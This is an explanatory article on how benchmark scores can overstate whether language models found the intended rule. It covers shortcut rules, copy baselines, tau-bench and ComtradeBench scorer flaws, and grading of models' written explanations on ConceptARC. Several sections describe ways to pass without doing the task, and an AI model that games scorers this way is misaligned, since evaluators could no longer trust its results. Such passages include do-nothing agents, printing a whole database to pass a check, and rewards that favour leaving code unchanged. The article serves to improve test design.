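# Testing whether a language model has grasped a rule, when matching a reference answer does not show it

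## What a matched reference answer is taken to show

Researchers often test whether a language model can work out a rule by showing it a few demonstrations, which are inputs paired with the outputs that some transformation produces from them. They then give the model a new input and ask for the corresponding output. A program compares the model's output with the correct output stored beforehand, called the reference answer. The model's output accuracy is the share of items on which the two match.

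Scoring against a reference answer needs no human judge, and two laboratories that score the same output will agree. Almost everyone who runs such a test wants to know whether the model has grasped the rule, since a grasped rule would carry over to inputs that nobody has tried. Strictly, a correct output shows only that whatever the model did gives the right result on that input. But testers infer that the model found the rule, because it saw only the demonstrations and the new input was not among them.

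### The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

The best-known test of this form is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Chollet designed its 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept 200 of them secret. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one transformation turns the first grid of every pair into the second, such as "extract the colour of the topmost stripe" or "move all objects to the red boundary". The solver then gets a test grid and has to construct the output grid, with no list of candidates to choose from. A grid can be as small as a single cell or as large as 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). Language models nearly always receive the grids as text, with the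 digits 0 to 9 standing for the colours.

Only an exact match counts, so one wrong cell fails the whole grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes the common convention that a puzzle counts as solved if either of two submitted grids matches the reference answer.

The puzzles in Chollet's corpus draw on things people seem to know very early in life, such as that objects hold together, how to count small numbers, and what "inside" and "above" mean. Chollet argued that a test built on this knowledge could measure a humanlike general intelligence, not just skill at filling in grids, and allow fair comparisons between people and machines. Later scores were interpreted the same way. In 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's model o3 scored 88% on 100 puzzles that the public had not seen, while the best program in that year's contest had scored about 54% on a different hidden set. Chollet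 called the result "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities".

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence. Performance is what a subject does, such as its score on a test. Competence is the general ability that the test's author wants to measure. A subject can show either one without the other. Beger and colleagues point out that in nearly all evaluations on ARC and related benchmarks, researchers have reported performance and assumed that it tracks competence.

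### A test small enough to check by hand

Suppose the intended rule in a test is to move the largest number to the end and keep the others in their original order. The two demonstrations are [3,9,4] to [3,4,9] and [8,1,5] to [1,5,8]. The test input is [2,6,3], and the reference answer is [2,3,6]. A model infers from the demonstrations that the rule is "sort ascending", answers [2,3,6], and passes.

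Sorting is a shortcut rule here, meaning that it fits the demonstrations but differs from the intended rule on some other inputs. For example, the intended rule turns [5,9,2] into [5,2,9], while sorting turns it into [2,5,9]. The model's success on [2,6,3] is therefore a false pass, which is a correct output produced without the intended rule. The output alone doesn't reveal this, because a model using the intended rule would have written the same three numbers.

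The test's author could have ended up with these examples without much bad luck. The two rules agree whenever the two smaller numbers are already in ascending order, as they are in half of all orderings of three different numbers. If someone picks two demonstrations and a test input at random, there is a one in eight chance that none of the three separates the rules. Longer lists reduce this risk, because with *n* different numbers the rules agree on only one ordering in (*n* − 1)!, which is one in six for lists of four and one in 24 for lists of five. But longer lists help only against a shortcut the author has thought of.

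A second shortcut, "move every number above 7 to the end", also fits both demonstrations, but on the other two lists it behaves quite differently from sorting.

| Input | Intended rule | Sort ascending | Move numbers above 7 to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3,9,4] (demonstration) | [3,4,9] | [3,4,9] | [3,4,9] |
| [8,1,5] (demonstration) | [1,5,8] | [1,5,8] | [1,5,8] |
| [2,6,3] | [2,3,6] | [2,3,6] | [2,6,3] |
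| [5,9,2] | [5,2,9] | [2,5,9] | [5,2,9] |

A model that sorts fails on the list [5,9,2], while a model that looks for numbers above 7 passes. On [2,6,3], the reverse happens. Using both lists catches both shortcuts, but others remain. For any list the author has not used, say [7,1,4], we can define a rule that agrees with the intended rule everywhere except that it returns [7,1,4] unchanged. That rule fits every example in the table. The author can add [7,1,4] to the test, but the same construction then works with another unused list. In general, no finite number of examples determines a single rule, because every function *f* with *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for each *i* fits the examples (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ), whatever it returns on other inputs.

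People can solve the puzzles despite this because they prefer simple rules. ARC openly relies on that preference, assuming that a simple combination of basic notions that fits the demonstrations describes them better than a complicated one. This assumption excludes the rule with the odd exception for [7,1,4], but not sorting, which most people would probably call *simpler* than the rule the author had in mind. A person who sorted these lists would have made no mistake, and the fault would lie with the demonstrations. Similarly, Beger and colleagues do not count rules that fit the demonstrations in an unintended way as incorrect, only as mismatched with what the puzzle's author meant. *PotARCin* acknowledges that ARC puzzles are "generally underspecified", so a pair its scoring treats as invalid may still follow some other rule that explains the demonstrations.

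Where a test builder puts the separating example matters a lot, because it affects whether a model that sorts clearly deserves its mark. If [5,9,2] to [5,2,9] is a third demonstration, a model that still sorts has overlooked evidence it was given. If [5,9,2] appears only as a test input, a model that sorts gets the same mark for a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong.

The opposite error, a false fail, is just as easy to produce. It occurs when a model has found the intended rule but gives an incorrect output. Say the author shows [5,9,2] as a picture, and the model misreads the 9 as a 4. It moves the largest of 5, 4 and 2 to the end and answers [4,2,5]. Formatting can also cause a false fail, because an exact-match program may reject the right numbers if they are in the wrong notation.

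A second attempt lets some of these models pass, but it also helps a model that has not settled between the two rules. Such a model can submit both [5,2,9] and [2,5,9] and pass, although with one attempt it would have had no better than an even chance of picking the right answer. Both kinds of error occur in practice. Beger and colleagues compared models' written rules with the intended ones and found that accuracy alone could overrate the models on text and underrate them on images.

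### An early warning

Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, argued that people read too much into a machine's correct answer because they assume the machine resembles a person. A person who recognises one instance of a concept can usually recognise others, so one right answer is good evidence that the person has grasped the concept. The same can't be assumed of a machine, so they proposed testing machines with many puzzles about one concept, varying how the concept appears.

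RAVEN is a set of machine-generated puzzles modelled on an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three matrix of shapes with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing shape from eight candidates. The generator made the wrong candidates by altering attributes of the right one, so a solver could find the answer by taking the most common value of each attribute, such as shape or size, among the candidates. Neural networks that saw only the candidates got more than 90% right without using the rules in the matrix. People who saw the whole puzzle averaged 84%.

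Odouard and Mitchell chose two networks, MRNet and SCL, that score each candidate separately and so could not exploit this flaw. They trained both on 30,000 RAVEN puzzles and tested them on 10,000 more of the same kind, where MRNet scored 73% and SCL 89%. They then wrote 210 new puzzles by hand on sameness, where something stays constant along each row, and 80 on progression, where something increases or decreases. The training puzzles had included versions of both concepts. MRNet dropped to 49% on sameness and 44% on progression, and SCL dropped to 62% and 68%. Both networks solved a puzzle in which colour stayed constant along the rows but failed one in which the number and shape of the objects stayed constant.

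Part of the drop may reflect the difficulty of the new puzzles, since they were designed to differ from the training distribution and the study did not measure how people did on them. The networks had also learned something, since guessing among eight candidates gives 12.5%. Still, anyone who took the 89% score to show that SCL understands sameness would have predicted a much better result than 62%.

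Their second case used ARC itself, and the evidence from it is thin. The program that came second in an early ARC contest had solved about 19% of the hidden puzzles, with three attempts at each. Odouard and Mitchell took two puzzles it had solved, one about top and bottom and one about boundaries, and wrote variations on each. The program solved four of the 14 variations in the first group (29%) and one of the 12 in the second (8%), so one more success would have raised either figure by seven or eight percentage points. Odouard and Mitchell offer these results only as an illustration of their method.

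Finding a rule is also different from grasping the concept behind it. In one original puzzle, the solver had to give the colour of the topmost stripe, and in one of its variations, the solver had to move an object below a stripe. Both involve "above" and "below", but the rules are different, so a program could find the intended rule in the first puzzle and still fail the second. The method therefore tests a broader claim than "the model found this rule". A test author should decide whether the claim at issue is about the rule or the concept before counting a failed variation as evidence of a false pass.

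### Where the scores stand

None of the systems in that study was a language model, and scores have since come close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that runs the ARC contests, listed ten entries at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by 20 November 2026, so the test no longer distinguishes those systems. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%.

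Much smaller systems have followed. The winning program in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%. These entries run without internet access on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on an openly available model. It reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four graphics cards and twelve hours of computing. Several agents write and test candidate transformation programs, and a further step then revises the proposed outputs.

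ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, no longer uses stored answers. It puts an agent into a small turn-based game without instructions, and the agent has to discover the goal and how the game works. The results depend heavily on the software around the model. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the gap for that model's predecessor, which scored 62.7% and 99.9%. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the adapted setup preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

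OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had earlier shown the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as responding that general settings open to every customer are fair, but software made for the benchmark is not.

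Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, holds a view that is common among people who build such tests. He says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a saturated benchmark would not prove that artificial general intelligence has arrived, while an unsolved one lets you be very confident that it has not. The first claim seems right, but the second overstates what failure shows, since changing two settings tripled a model's score without any change to the model.

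A score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 rules out luck, since even a three-by-three output grid has a billion possible colourings. It also shows that on nearly every puzzle the model did something that agrees with the intended rule on the test input, which no system could do two years earlier. It doesn't show that the model used the intended rule. Familiarity with similar puzzles may also have helped. *ARC Prize 2025* warned that models' reasoning still depends on how well their training covers a domain, and that this brings new forms of contamination, the leaking of test material into training. Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising their answers, but the model may still have practised on thousands of puzzles in the same style.

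A little bookkeeping shows where the uncertainty sits. Count everything as a share of all items:

found the intended rule = output accuracy − false passes + false fails

At 95.8% accuracy, false fails can make up at most 4.2% of the items, because only that many outputs were wrong. False passes could make up as much as 95.8%. Nobody believes the share is anywhere near that high, but 2% and 30% are both consistent with the score. When models scored 20%, it was reasonable to ask in how many of their failures they had still found the rule, but at scores near the top of the scale, almost all of the doubt is about the passes.

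## Measuring what a system scores by leaving the input unchanged

A pass is easiest to doubt when a system could earn it without looking at the demonstrations. Many transformations leave some inputs unchanged, and on those items a system that returns its input matches the reference answer. The copy baseline is the score of a system that always returns its input. In a test where a model acts on a database or a website, the equivalent is the score of an agent that does nothing.

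A tester can compute the copy baseline before running any model. If the items have inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and reference answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, and *s* is the scoring function, then

copy baseline = [*s*(*x*₁, *y*₁) + … + *s*(*xₙ*, *yₙ*)] / *n*

Under exact match, *s* is 1 when the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, so the copy baseline is the share of items that the rule leaves unchanged. Under partial credit, the baseline is the average similarity between the inputs and their reference answers, which can be much higher.

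### The six orderings of three numbers

The earlier rule moves the largest number to the end. Across the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3, it leaves [1,2,3] and [2,1,3] unchanged, because the 3 is already last, and changes the other four. A system that copies its input therefore passes two of the six items, or 33%, but none of the four that the rule changes.

| System | All six | The two unchanged items | The four changed items |
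|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Copy the input | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sort ascending | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Always change something | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The system in the last row moves the largest number to the end, but if that number is already there, it swaps the first two instead. It gets four items right, more than sorting does. A tester who deleted the two unchanged items because copying the input passes them would give this system full marks. It is better to keep such items and report them separately, because knowing when to change nothing is part of this rule, as it is in proofreading.

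ARC allows a second attempt, which makes copying more useful. A model that sorts could submit the sorted list first and the unchanged input second. It would then pass [2,1,3] as well as the three lists that sorting gets right, and score 67% without using the intended rule.

The copy baseline also depends on the inputs the test author picks. With *k* different numbers in random order, the largest is already last one time in *k*, so copying passes only 10% of lists of ten numbers. But a test of 50 such lists would contain only about five that need no change, too few to tell whether a model can recognize when to leave a list alone. To test that, the author has to add more of them on purpose.

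### Agents that do nothing

In 2025, the widely used benchmark tau-bench turned out to have a copy baseline higher than the score of a serious system. The benchmark tests whether an agent can serve the customers of an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's rules, and changes a database. For most tasks, a program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

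Some customers ask for things the rules don't allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. The database ends in that state whether the agent looks up the ticket, finds the rule and turns the customer down, or never replies.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

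This doesn't show that the GPT-4o agent was worse at airline work than an agent that did nothing, because the two may have passed quite different tasks. Suppose a share *u* of the tasks need no change and an agent scores *A* overall. Its accuracy on the remaining tasks then lies between (*A* − *u*)/(1 − *u*) and *A*/(1 − *u*), cut off at 0 and 1. For the GPT-4o agent, that range runs from 0% to 56%, so it may have made none of the required changes correctly or more than half of them. For an agent with an overall score of 95%, the range would be 92% to 100%. A high copy baseline therefore leaves the most uncertainty about middling scores.

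The refusal tasks are still useful for testing agents that readily make changes in other tasks. When such an agent leaves a non-refundable ticket alone, that is decent evidence that it applied the rule, but the same result is no evidence if the agent never changes anything. Readers therefore need to consider the scores on both groups of tasks together, which they can't do from a single combined percentage.

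Zhu and colleagues found a related flaw in a further 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. The scoring program only checked whether the agent's answer contained a piece of text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database. In WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites, the correct answer to some tasks is "N/A", and the language model judging those tasks accepted an empty reply.

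A scorer can judge outcomes accurately and still give credit to an agent that does nothing. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) replayed a successful tau-bench run through the official scorer, which gave it full marks. The score fell to zero when they corrupted what the agent had written to the database or replaced its answer with a wrong one. These checks are worth running, but they all start from a run in which the agent did something. On a refusal task, an empty run leaves the database in the correct final state, so comparing databases more accurately would not help.

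### Why partial credit favours copying

On an item that the rule changes, a copied input scores zero under exact match but usually earns some partial credit. Suppose the number-list test awarded a third of a mark for each number in the right position. Copying [1,3,2] would then earn a third of a mark, because the 1 is already in the right position. Copying would score 44% over all six orderings, compared with 33% under exact match, and 17% on the four changed items, compared with zero. If the scorer checked only that the right numbers appeared somewhere in the list, copying would score 100%.

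An unchanged copy of the input scores higher when the rule changes less of the grid. On a 30-by-30 grid where the rule recolours nine cells, the copy gets 99% of the cells right.

In *Text Editing by Command* (2020), Faltings, Galley and colleagues trained a model to edit single sentences from Wikipedia according to a written instruction, such as "add years in office". They compared it with a "parrot" baseline that returned every sentence unedited. One of their measures was BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words an output shares with the reference answer.

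| System | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 0.67 | 0% |
| Model given only the sentence | 0.62 | 17% |
| Model without the instruction | 0.65 | 20% |
| Model without background documents | 0.64 | 18% |
| Full model | 0.70 | 30% |

The parrot, which returns its input unchanged, had a higher BLEU score than all three weakened versions of the model, although each of them reproduced at least 17% of the reference answers exactly and the parrot reproduced none. It scored higher because most of an unedited sentence already matched the reference. The median sentence had 23 words, and the median edit inserted or deleted three. The full model's BLEU score was only 9% of the way from the parrot's score to a perfect one.

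Faltings and colleagues had expected this, and they also compared the words that each system inserted or deleted with those in the human edit. The parrot scored zero on that measure because it made no edits. It also scored zero on exact match, because the data contained only sentences that a Wikipedia editor had changed, so an unchanged sentence never matched the reference. Using only changed sentences prevents a system from gaining exact matches by copying its input, but it does not test whether the model would leave a good sentence alone.

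More sophisticated measures did not solve the problem. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined automatic measures that rely on language models. Its copy-source test submitted the source text as its own translation or summary and compared its score with that of a human-written version. Several measures gave the copy the higher score. Higher scores are better in every row below.

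| Measure | Task | Human-written text | Copied source |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | German–English translation | 0.114 | 0.126 |
| BERTScore (recall) | Summarising news | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| BARTScore (faithfulness) | Summarising news | −1.376 | −0.368 |
| UniEval (overall) | Summarising news | 0.864 | 0.920 |

Unchanged input scores well for a different reason on each metric. COMET-QE compares a translation with the source, without a reference translation, and does not check the output language, so untranslated German scores as a very faithful translation. BERTScore's recall version measures how much of the reference summary the output covers, and the full article covers nearly all of it. The precision version penalises surplus material and scores the copy far below the human summary. BARTScore averages a probability over the words of the output, so a copied article is not penalised for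 its length. Summing the probabilities instead corrects this, but gives an advantage to summaries that are too short.

UniEval is a harder case because it rates qualities that a copied article does have, such as coherence and consistency with the source. But the copy doesn't condense the article, so it isn't a summary.

He et al. suggest rejecting outputs that match the source, and checking the length of summaries and the language of translations. These checks work well for tasks where a copy is never right. In tau-bench's refusal tasks, however, correct answers leave the input unchanged, so the first check would reject all of them.

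Scoring for agents has since had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues audited ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data source, removes duplicates and submits the rest. The original scorer awarded points for the form of the submission, the agent's description of it and a tidy log, but never compared the records with the true ones. An empty file with a well-made description and log scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. On one task, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.523 from the original scorer for submissions that scored zero against the true records.

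### Unchanged answers in recent editing studies

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 track unchanged answers in different ways. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models edit code that other models wrote. Five models first wrote their own versions of functions from public software projects. An editing model then had to make a change taken from the project's history, and a set of tests checked whether it had succeeded.

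Before using a task, Zhong and colleagues ran the tests on the unchanged function and discarded the task if it passed them all. By their counts, summed over the five models, this step removed 1,270 of 3,188 candidates. Without it, copying the function unchanged would have scored about 40%.

They give two reasons why an unedited function might pass. Sometimes the tests don't cover the part of the code that was due to change. One of their examples only tidies the code without altering its behaviour, so no behavioural test could detect the change, and the item can be dropped without loss. In other cases, the model's version already did what the change was meant to achieve, so leaving it alone was correct. Discarding those tasks made sense for a study of how much models edit, but they would be worth keeping as a separate group in a test of whether a model understands the requested change.

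After this step, an unedited function can no longer pass every test, but it can still compile and pass some of them. Zhong and colleagues had trained a small model, Olmo3 7B, to make smaller edits, and the trained version returned the code unchanged in 19.94% of cases. To find out whether these unchanged outputs had inflated its results, they split the tasks by whether the trained model had changed the code. Each cell below gives the percentage of edits that compiled, first for the original model and then for the trained one.

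| Model that wrote the code | All tasks | Trained model changed nothing | Trained model changed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 32.67 / 41.46 | 23.91 / 33.70 | 34.25 / 42.86 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.51 / 37.28 | 20.00 / 27.50 | 30.32 / 39.36 |
| Olmo3 7B | 39.24 / 37.97 | 27.78 / 22.22 | 42.62 / 42.62 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 31.11 / 37.78 | 9.38 / 18.75 | 34.72 / 40.93 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 32.63 / 45.75 | 31.37 / 37.25 | 33.15 / 49.32 |

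The trained model's lead doesn't come from leaving code alone. On code by Qwen3.5, for example, the lead is 8.8 percentage points over all tasks and 8.6 points over the tasks where the model changed the code. On code by Haiku 4.5, the lead grows from 13 points to 16 when only the changed tasks are counted.

The trained model's figures in the middle column are the scores for leaving the input unchanged on those tasks. In four of the five rows, these scores are higher than the original model's, so the original model's attempts must often have broken code that would have compiled.

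The split depends on the trained model's own behaviour, and the model may have declined mainly the tasks it could not do. The original model also did worse on the declined tasks in every row, which suggests they were harder. A split by what each item requires, like the one in the number-list table, avoids this problem because the author fixes the groups before any model runs.

The training reward probably explains why the model returned so much code unchanged. Zhong and colleagues multiplied a score for small edits by a score for working code. A perfect edit of the same size as the developer's gets 1/(1 + 0.33), or about 0.75. An untouched function that compiles and passes its old tests but none of the new ones gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for working code and almost exactly 1 for edit size, so its total reward is about 80% of that for a perfect edit. If failed attempts get nothing, the model's expected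 reward is higher when it leaves the code unchanged, unless its chance of success is above 80%.

In *Causal Edit Serialization*, Robinson (2026) trained small models to repair text by writing a list of edits instead of the whole passage. Under the reward formula, leaving text unchanged when it needed a change scores about −0.04, while an exact repair scores more than 1. The penalty for a harmful edit can be far larger than 0.04, so a very unsure model still has an incentive to leave the text unchanged.

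Robinson also reports how often each system returned its input unchanged and how often it restored a damaged passage exactly. Two of the comparison systems never produced a usable list of edits. The evaluation program counted these failures as unchanged text, so both had a copy rate of 100%. Both also scored 0.10% on exact restoration, or one passage in 1,000. Since neither system had changed anything, that passage must have been identical to its clean version from the start. Returning the input unchanged therefore scores 0.10% on exact match, and copying explains almost none of the main system's 5.27%.

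Other measures in the same study would have been misleading without the copy rate. In one experiment, a model wrote valid edit lists 96.93% of the time, but 90.40% of its outputs left the input unchanged. Another measure was the average change in similarity to the clean text. A system that changes nothing scores zero on it, which Robinson says "represents abstention, not effective correction", but that is still well above the −0.68 scored by a system that rewrote whole passages.

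### Handing back the output

Some testers reverse the task by showing the model an output and asking for an input that could have produced it. The easiest answer is then to repeat the output unchanged, which is correct for many rules.

Call the rule *f*, and suppose that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, so that *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*. The tester chooses an *x*, shows the model *y* = *f*(*x*), and accepts any answer that *f* turns into *y*. The answer *y* itself passes, because

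*f*(*y*) = *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) = *y*

Moving the largest number to the end is a rule of this kind. If the tester shows the output [2,1,3] and asks for an input that produces it, the model can answer [2,1,3], since the largest number is already last. Copying the output works whichever of the six orderings the tester started with, so the copy baseline rises from 33% when the model is asked for the output to 100% when it is asked for an input.

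Many rules for coloured grids also have no effect when applied a second time. Examples are moving all the objects to the red boundary and filling the holes in a shape. But mirroring a grid a second time restores the original, so it leaves the grid unchanged only if the grid is symmetric.

*PotARCin*, which tests several uses of the same ARC rule, includes an "inversion" task in which the model must give an input grid that would produce a given output under that rule. The prompt printed by Beger and colleagues doesn't forbid returning the output itself, although their prompt for another task, in which the model invents a new input-output pair, does require the two grids to differ. The scoring they describe doesn't forbid it either, since the verifier is a program that applies the intended rule to the proposed grid and checks only that the result matches the output shown.

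We don't know how often models take advantage of this. Inversion was the easiest of the five tasks for every model, and some models did much better at it than at the forward task. On 50 new handmade puzzles, Kimi K2.5 produced the right output 17% of the time but a valid input 47% of the time. Returning outputs unchanged could produce this gap, but so could the greater number of right answers, since an inversion question often has many and the forward question has one. Beger and colleagues observe that models often exploit the task by giving the simplest valid example, but they don't report how many answers were identical to the grid shown. Anyone could find the copy baseline by running each puzzle's verifier on that puzzle's outputs and counting how many stay the same.

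They did compute a comparable baseline for a different task, in which a model labels five input-output pairs as valid or invalid and has to get all five right. On the new puzzles, always answering "invalid" scores 16%. One of the five models scored 14% and another 19%. Without the baseline, readers could easily miss that both scores are close to what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

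### Guarding a test against copying

Before using an item, the author should run the scorer on its untouched input. For an agent, this means a complete run in which the agent does nothing. If an item that is supposed to need a change passes, either the scorer is too weak or the change wasn't needed. If the scorer is too weak, the author should improve it or drop the item. If the change wasn't needed, the item belongs with those that should be left unchanged.

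When a question calls for a change, the scoring should reject an answer that makes none. Exact match already does this on forward questions. On questions that show an output and ask for an input, the author can reject an answer identical to that output, but only if the author's original input was different from it. If the rule is to mirror a grid and the grid is symmetric, the only correct answer is the output itself.

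Zhu and colleagues recommend making the correct final state complicated enough that a trivial change is unlikely to produce it, and comparing the parts of the state that should have stayed the same. Neither step helps when the agent should refuse, because the correct final state is then the same as the starting state. A test builder could instead have the agent record each refusal, and the rule behind it, in the database. A refusal would then leave a different state from doing nothing, so the existing scorer could score the two differently.

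The test also needs items that should be left unchanged. Robinson tested one model on 5,000 sentences with grammatical errors and on the corrected versions of the same sentences. The model changed 22.74% of the faulty sentences, and a language model judge rated 619 of the results as better and 382 as worse. It also changed 3.48% of the corrected sentences. A stricter filter on its edits lowered that rate to 1.48%, but also lowered the share of faulty sentences it changed to 17.60%. The rates for faulty and corrected sentences are both necessary, because a system that changes nothing would score perfectly on the corrected ones.

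The choice of inputs matters even for very simple rules. A common step in neural networks replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Zhu and colleagues point out that random negative inputs can't show whether a program carries out this step, because a program that always returns zero would also pass. If all the inputs were positive, a program that returns them unchanged would pass, so the test needs a mixture of negative and positive inputs to catch both faulty programs.

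Test items can also be paired so that one needs a change and the other doesn't, such as the same request for a refundable and a non-refundable ticket. If an agent gets credit only when it handles both correctly, one that does nothing scores zero, and so does one that grants every request.

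## Asking the model for its rule and grading the explanation

These precautions guard against copying, but a model that sorts the lists can still pass some items. Asking the model is the most direct way to find out which rule it followed.

The tester asks the model for the rule and the output in a single answer and grades them separately. A program compares the output with the reference answer. A person or another language model checks whether the stated rule fits the demonstrations and, if it does, whether it is the intended rule. Together, the two grades place each item in one of six groups.

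| Stated rule | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| The intended rule | Genuine pass | False fail |
| Another rule that fits the demonstrations | False pass | Failure through a different rule |
| A rule that does not fit the demonstrations | False pass | Ordinary failure |

Counting the items in each group gives the number of false passes and false fails, which output accuracy alone doesn't show. But these counts are reliable only if graders can recognise the intended rule and the model used the rule it wrote down.

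### The ConceptARC study

Beger and colleagues applied this procedure in their study of written rules, first posted in October 2025. They used ConceptARC, a 2023 set of ARC-style puzzles designed to be easy for people. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. The study counted each of the 480 test grids as a separate task.

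The tested models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all released in the first half of 2025. Each received the grids once as rows of digits and once as images, and returned a rule and a grid together, with one attempt per task. In the main comparison, the models could also run Python code. The human results came from unpublished data from the original ConceptARC study, whose participants saw images, built the output grid in an editor and wrote down their rule.

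The team gave each rule one of three main grades. A "correct-intended" rule captures the abstraction that the puzzle's author had in mind, a "correct-unintended" rule works on the demonstrations without capturing that abstraction, and an "incorrect" rule fails on the demonstrations. Rules for one puzzle, in which the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, received all three grades. A human participant and Claude both described the intended rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the demonstrations, so the team graded it correct-unintended. o3 proposed deleting all the smallest objects, which the team graded incorrect because it did not fit all the demonstrations.

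One person graded each rule, a second reviewed the grade, and the team discussed any doubtful cases. To test the grading, four annotators independently graded the same 192 rules. Any two of them agreed on 84.8% on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.70:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply that graders would have agreed about half the time by chance, and that their actual agreement was 70% of the way from that level to perfect agreement. Two graders still disagreed on about 15 of every 100 rules.

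The counts below follow from the study's percentages.

| Model and input | Right grid | Right grid without the intended rule | Wrong grid with the intended rule | Intended rule, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 363 (75.6%) | 99 | 11 | 275 (57.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 290 (60.4%) | 80 | 11 | 221 (46.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 264 (55.0%) | 52 | 64 | 276 (57.5%) |
| o3, images | 140 (29.2%) | 42 | 94 | 192 (40.0%) |

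With text, o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of the grids it got right. The figure was about the same for Gemini and about 19% for Claude, excluding three Claude rules that the team could not classify.

Claude's output accuracy was 20 points below o3's, but its explanations gave the intended rule just as often (last column). Part of the accuracy gap came from formatting, since accepting other grid formats would have raised Claude's accuracy to 59.2%. Accuracy alone would have misled a tester about which model had found more of the rules.

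When given the tasks as images, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of them but produced the right grid on only 29.2%, often because it had misread the input grid. Claude and Gemini also stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid (14.4% against 6.9% for Claude, and 23.5% against 5.8% for Gemini).

People got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of those correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 27% for o3. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the team could not classify 18.8% of the rules behind people's correct grids. In those cases, the participant had written nothing useful or the rule was unclear. Leaving them out raises the human figure to about 9%, and counting them all as unintended or incorrect raises it to 26%. The true figure is unlikely to be that high, but the data don't exclude it.

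The original experimenters also recorded people's rules only when the grid was correct, so we can't say how often people found the intended rule but got the grid wrong. Nor can we compare people's total with the last column of the table.

### Two rules that fit by coincidence

In one puzzle about "above" and "below", the solver has to recognise that one of two colours is out of place. o3's rule was instead to find the colour with the largest numeric code and extend it upwards over the other. In both demonstrations, the out-of-place colour happened to have the larger code. The codes are arbitrary labels, and a person looking at coloured squares has no reason to think of one colour as larger than another. Swapping the two codes would leave the puzzle looking much the same to a person, but o3's rule would then pick out the wrong colour.

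Claude relied on a different kind of coincidence in a puzzle that asks which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom. It chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. The bottom shape often has the lowest density because the shapes above it hide some of its cells. But suppose a hollow 4-by-4 frame covers three cells at one corner of a solid 5-by-5 square. The square still shows 22 of its 25 cells, a density of 0.88, while the frame fills 12 of 16, or 0.75. Claude's rule would then choose the frame, which is on top.

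According to Beger and colleagues, the density rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so adding those grids to the test would not have exposed the flaw that reading the rule revealed.

Unintended rules were common for some concepts and rare for others. With text input, they made up 71% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations in puzzles about overlapping shapes, and 52% in puzzles about cleaning up noise. The average over all concepts was about 30%.

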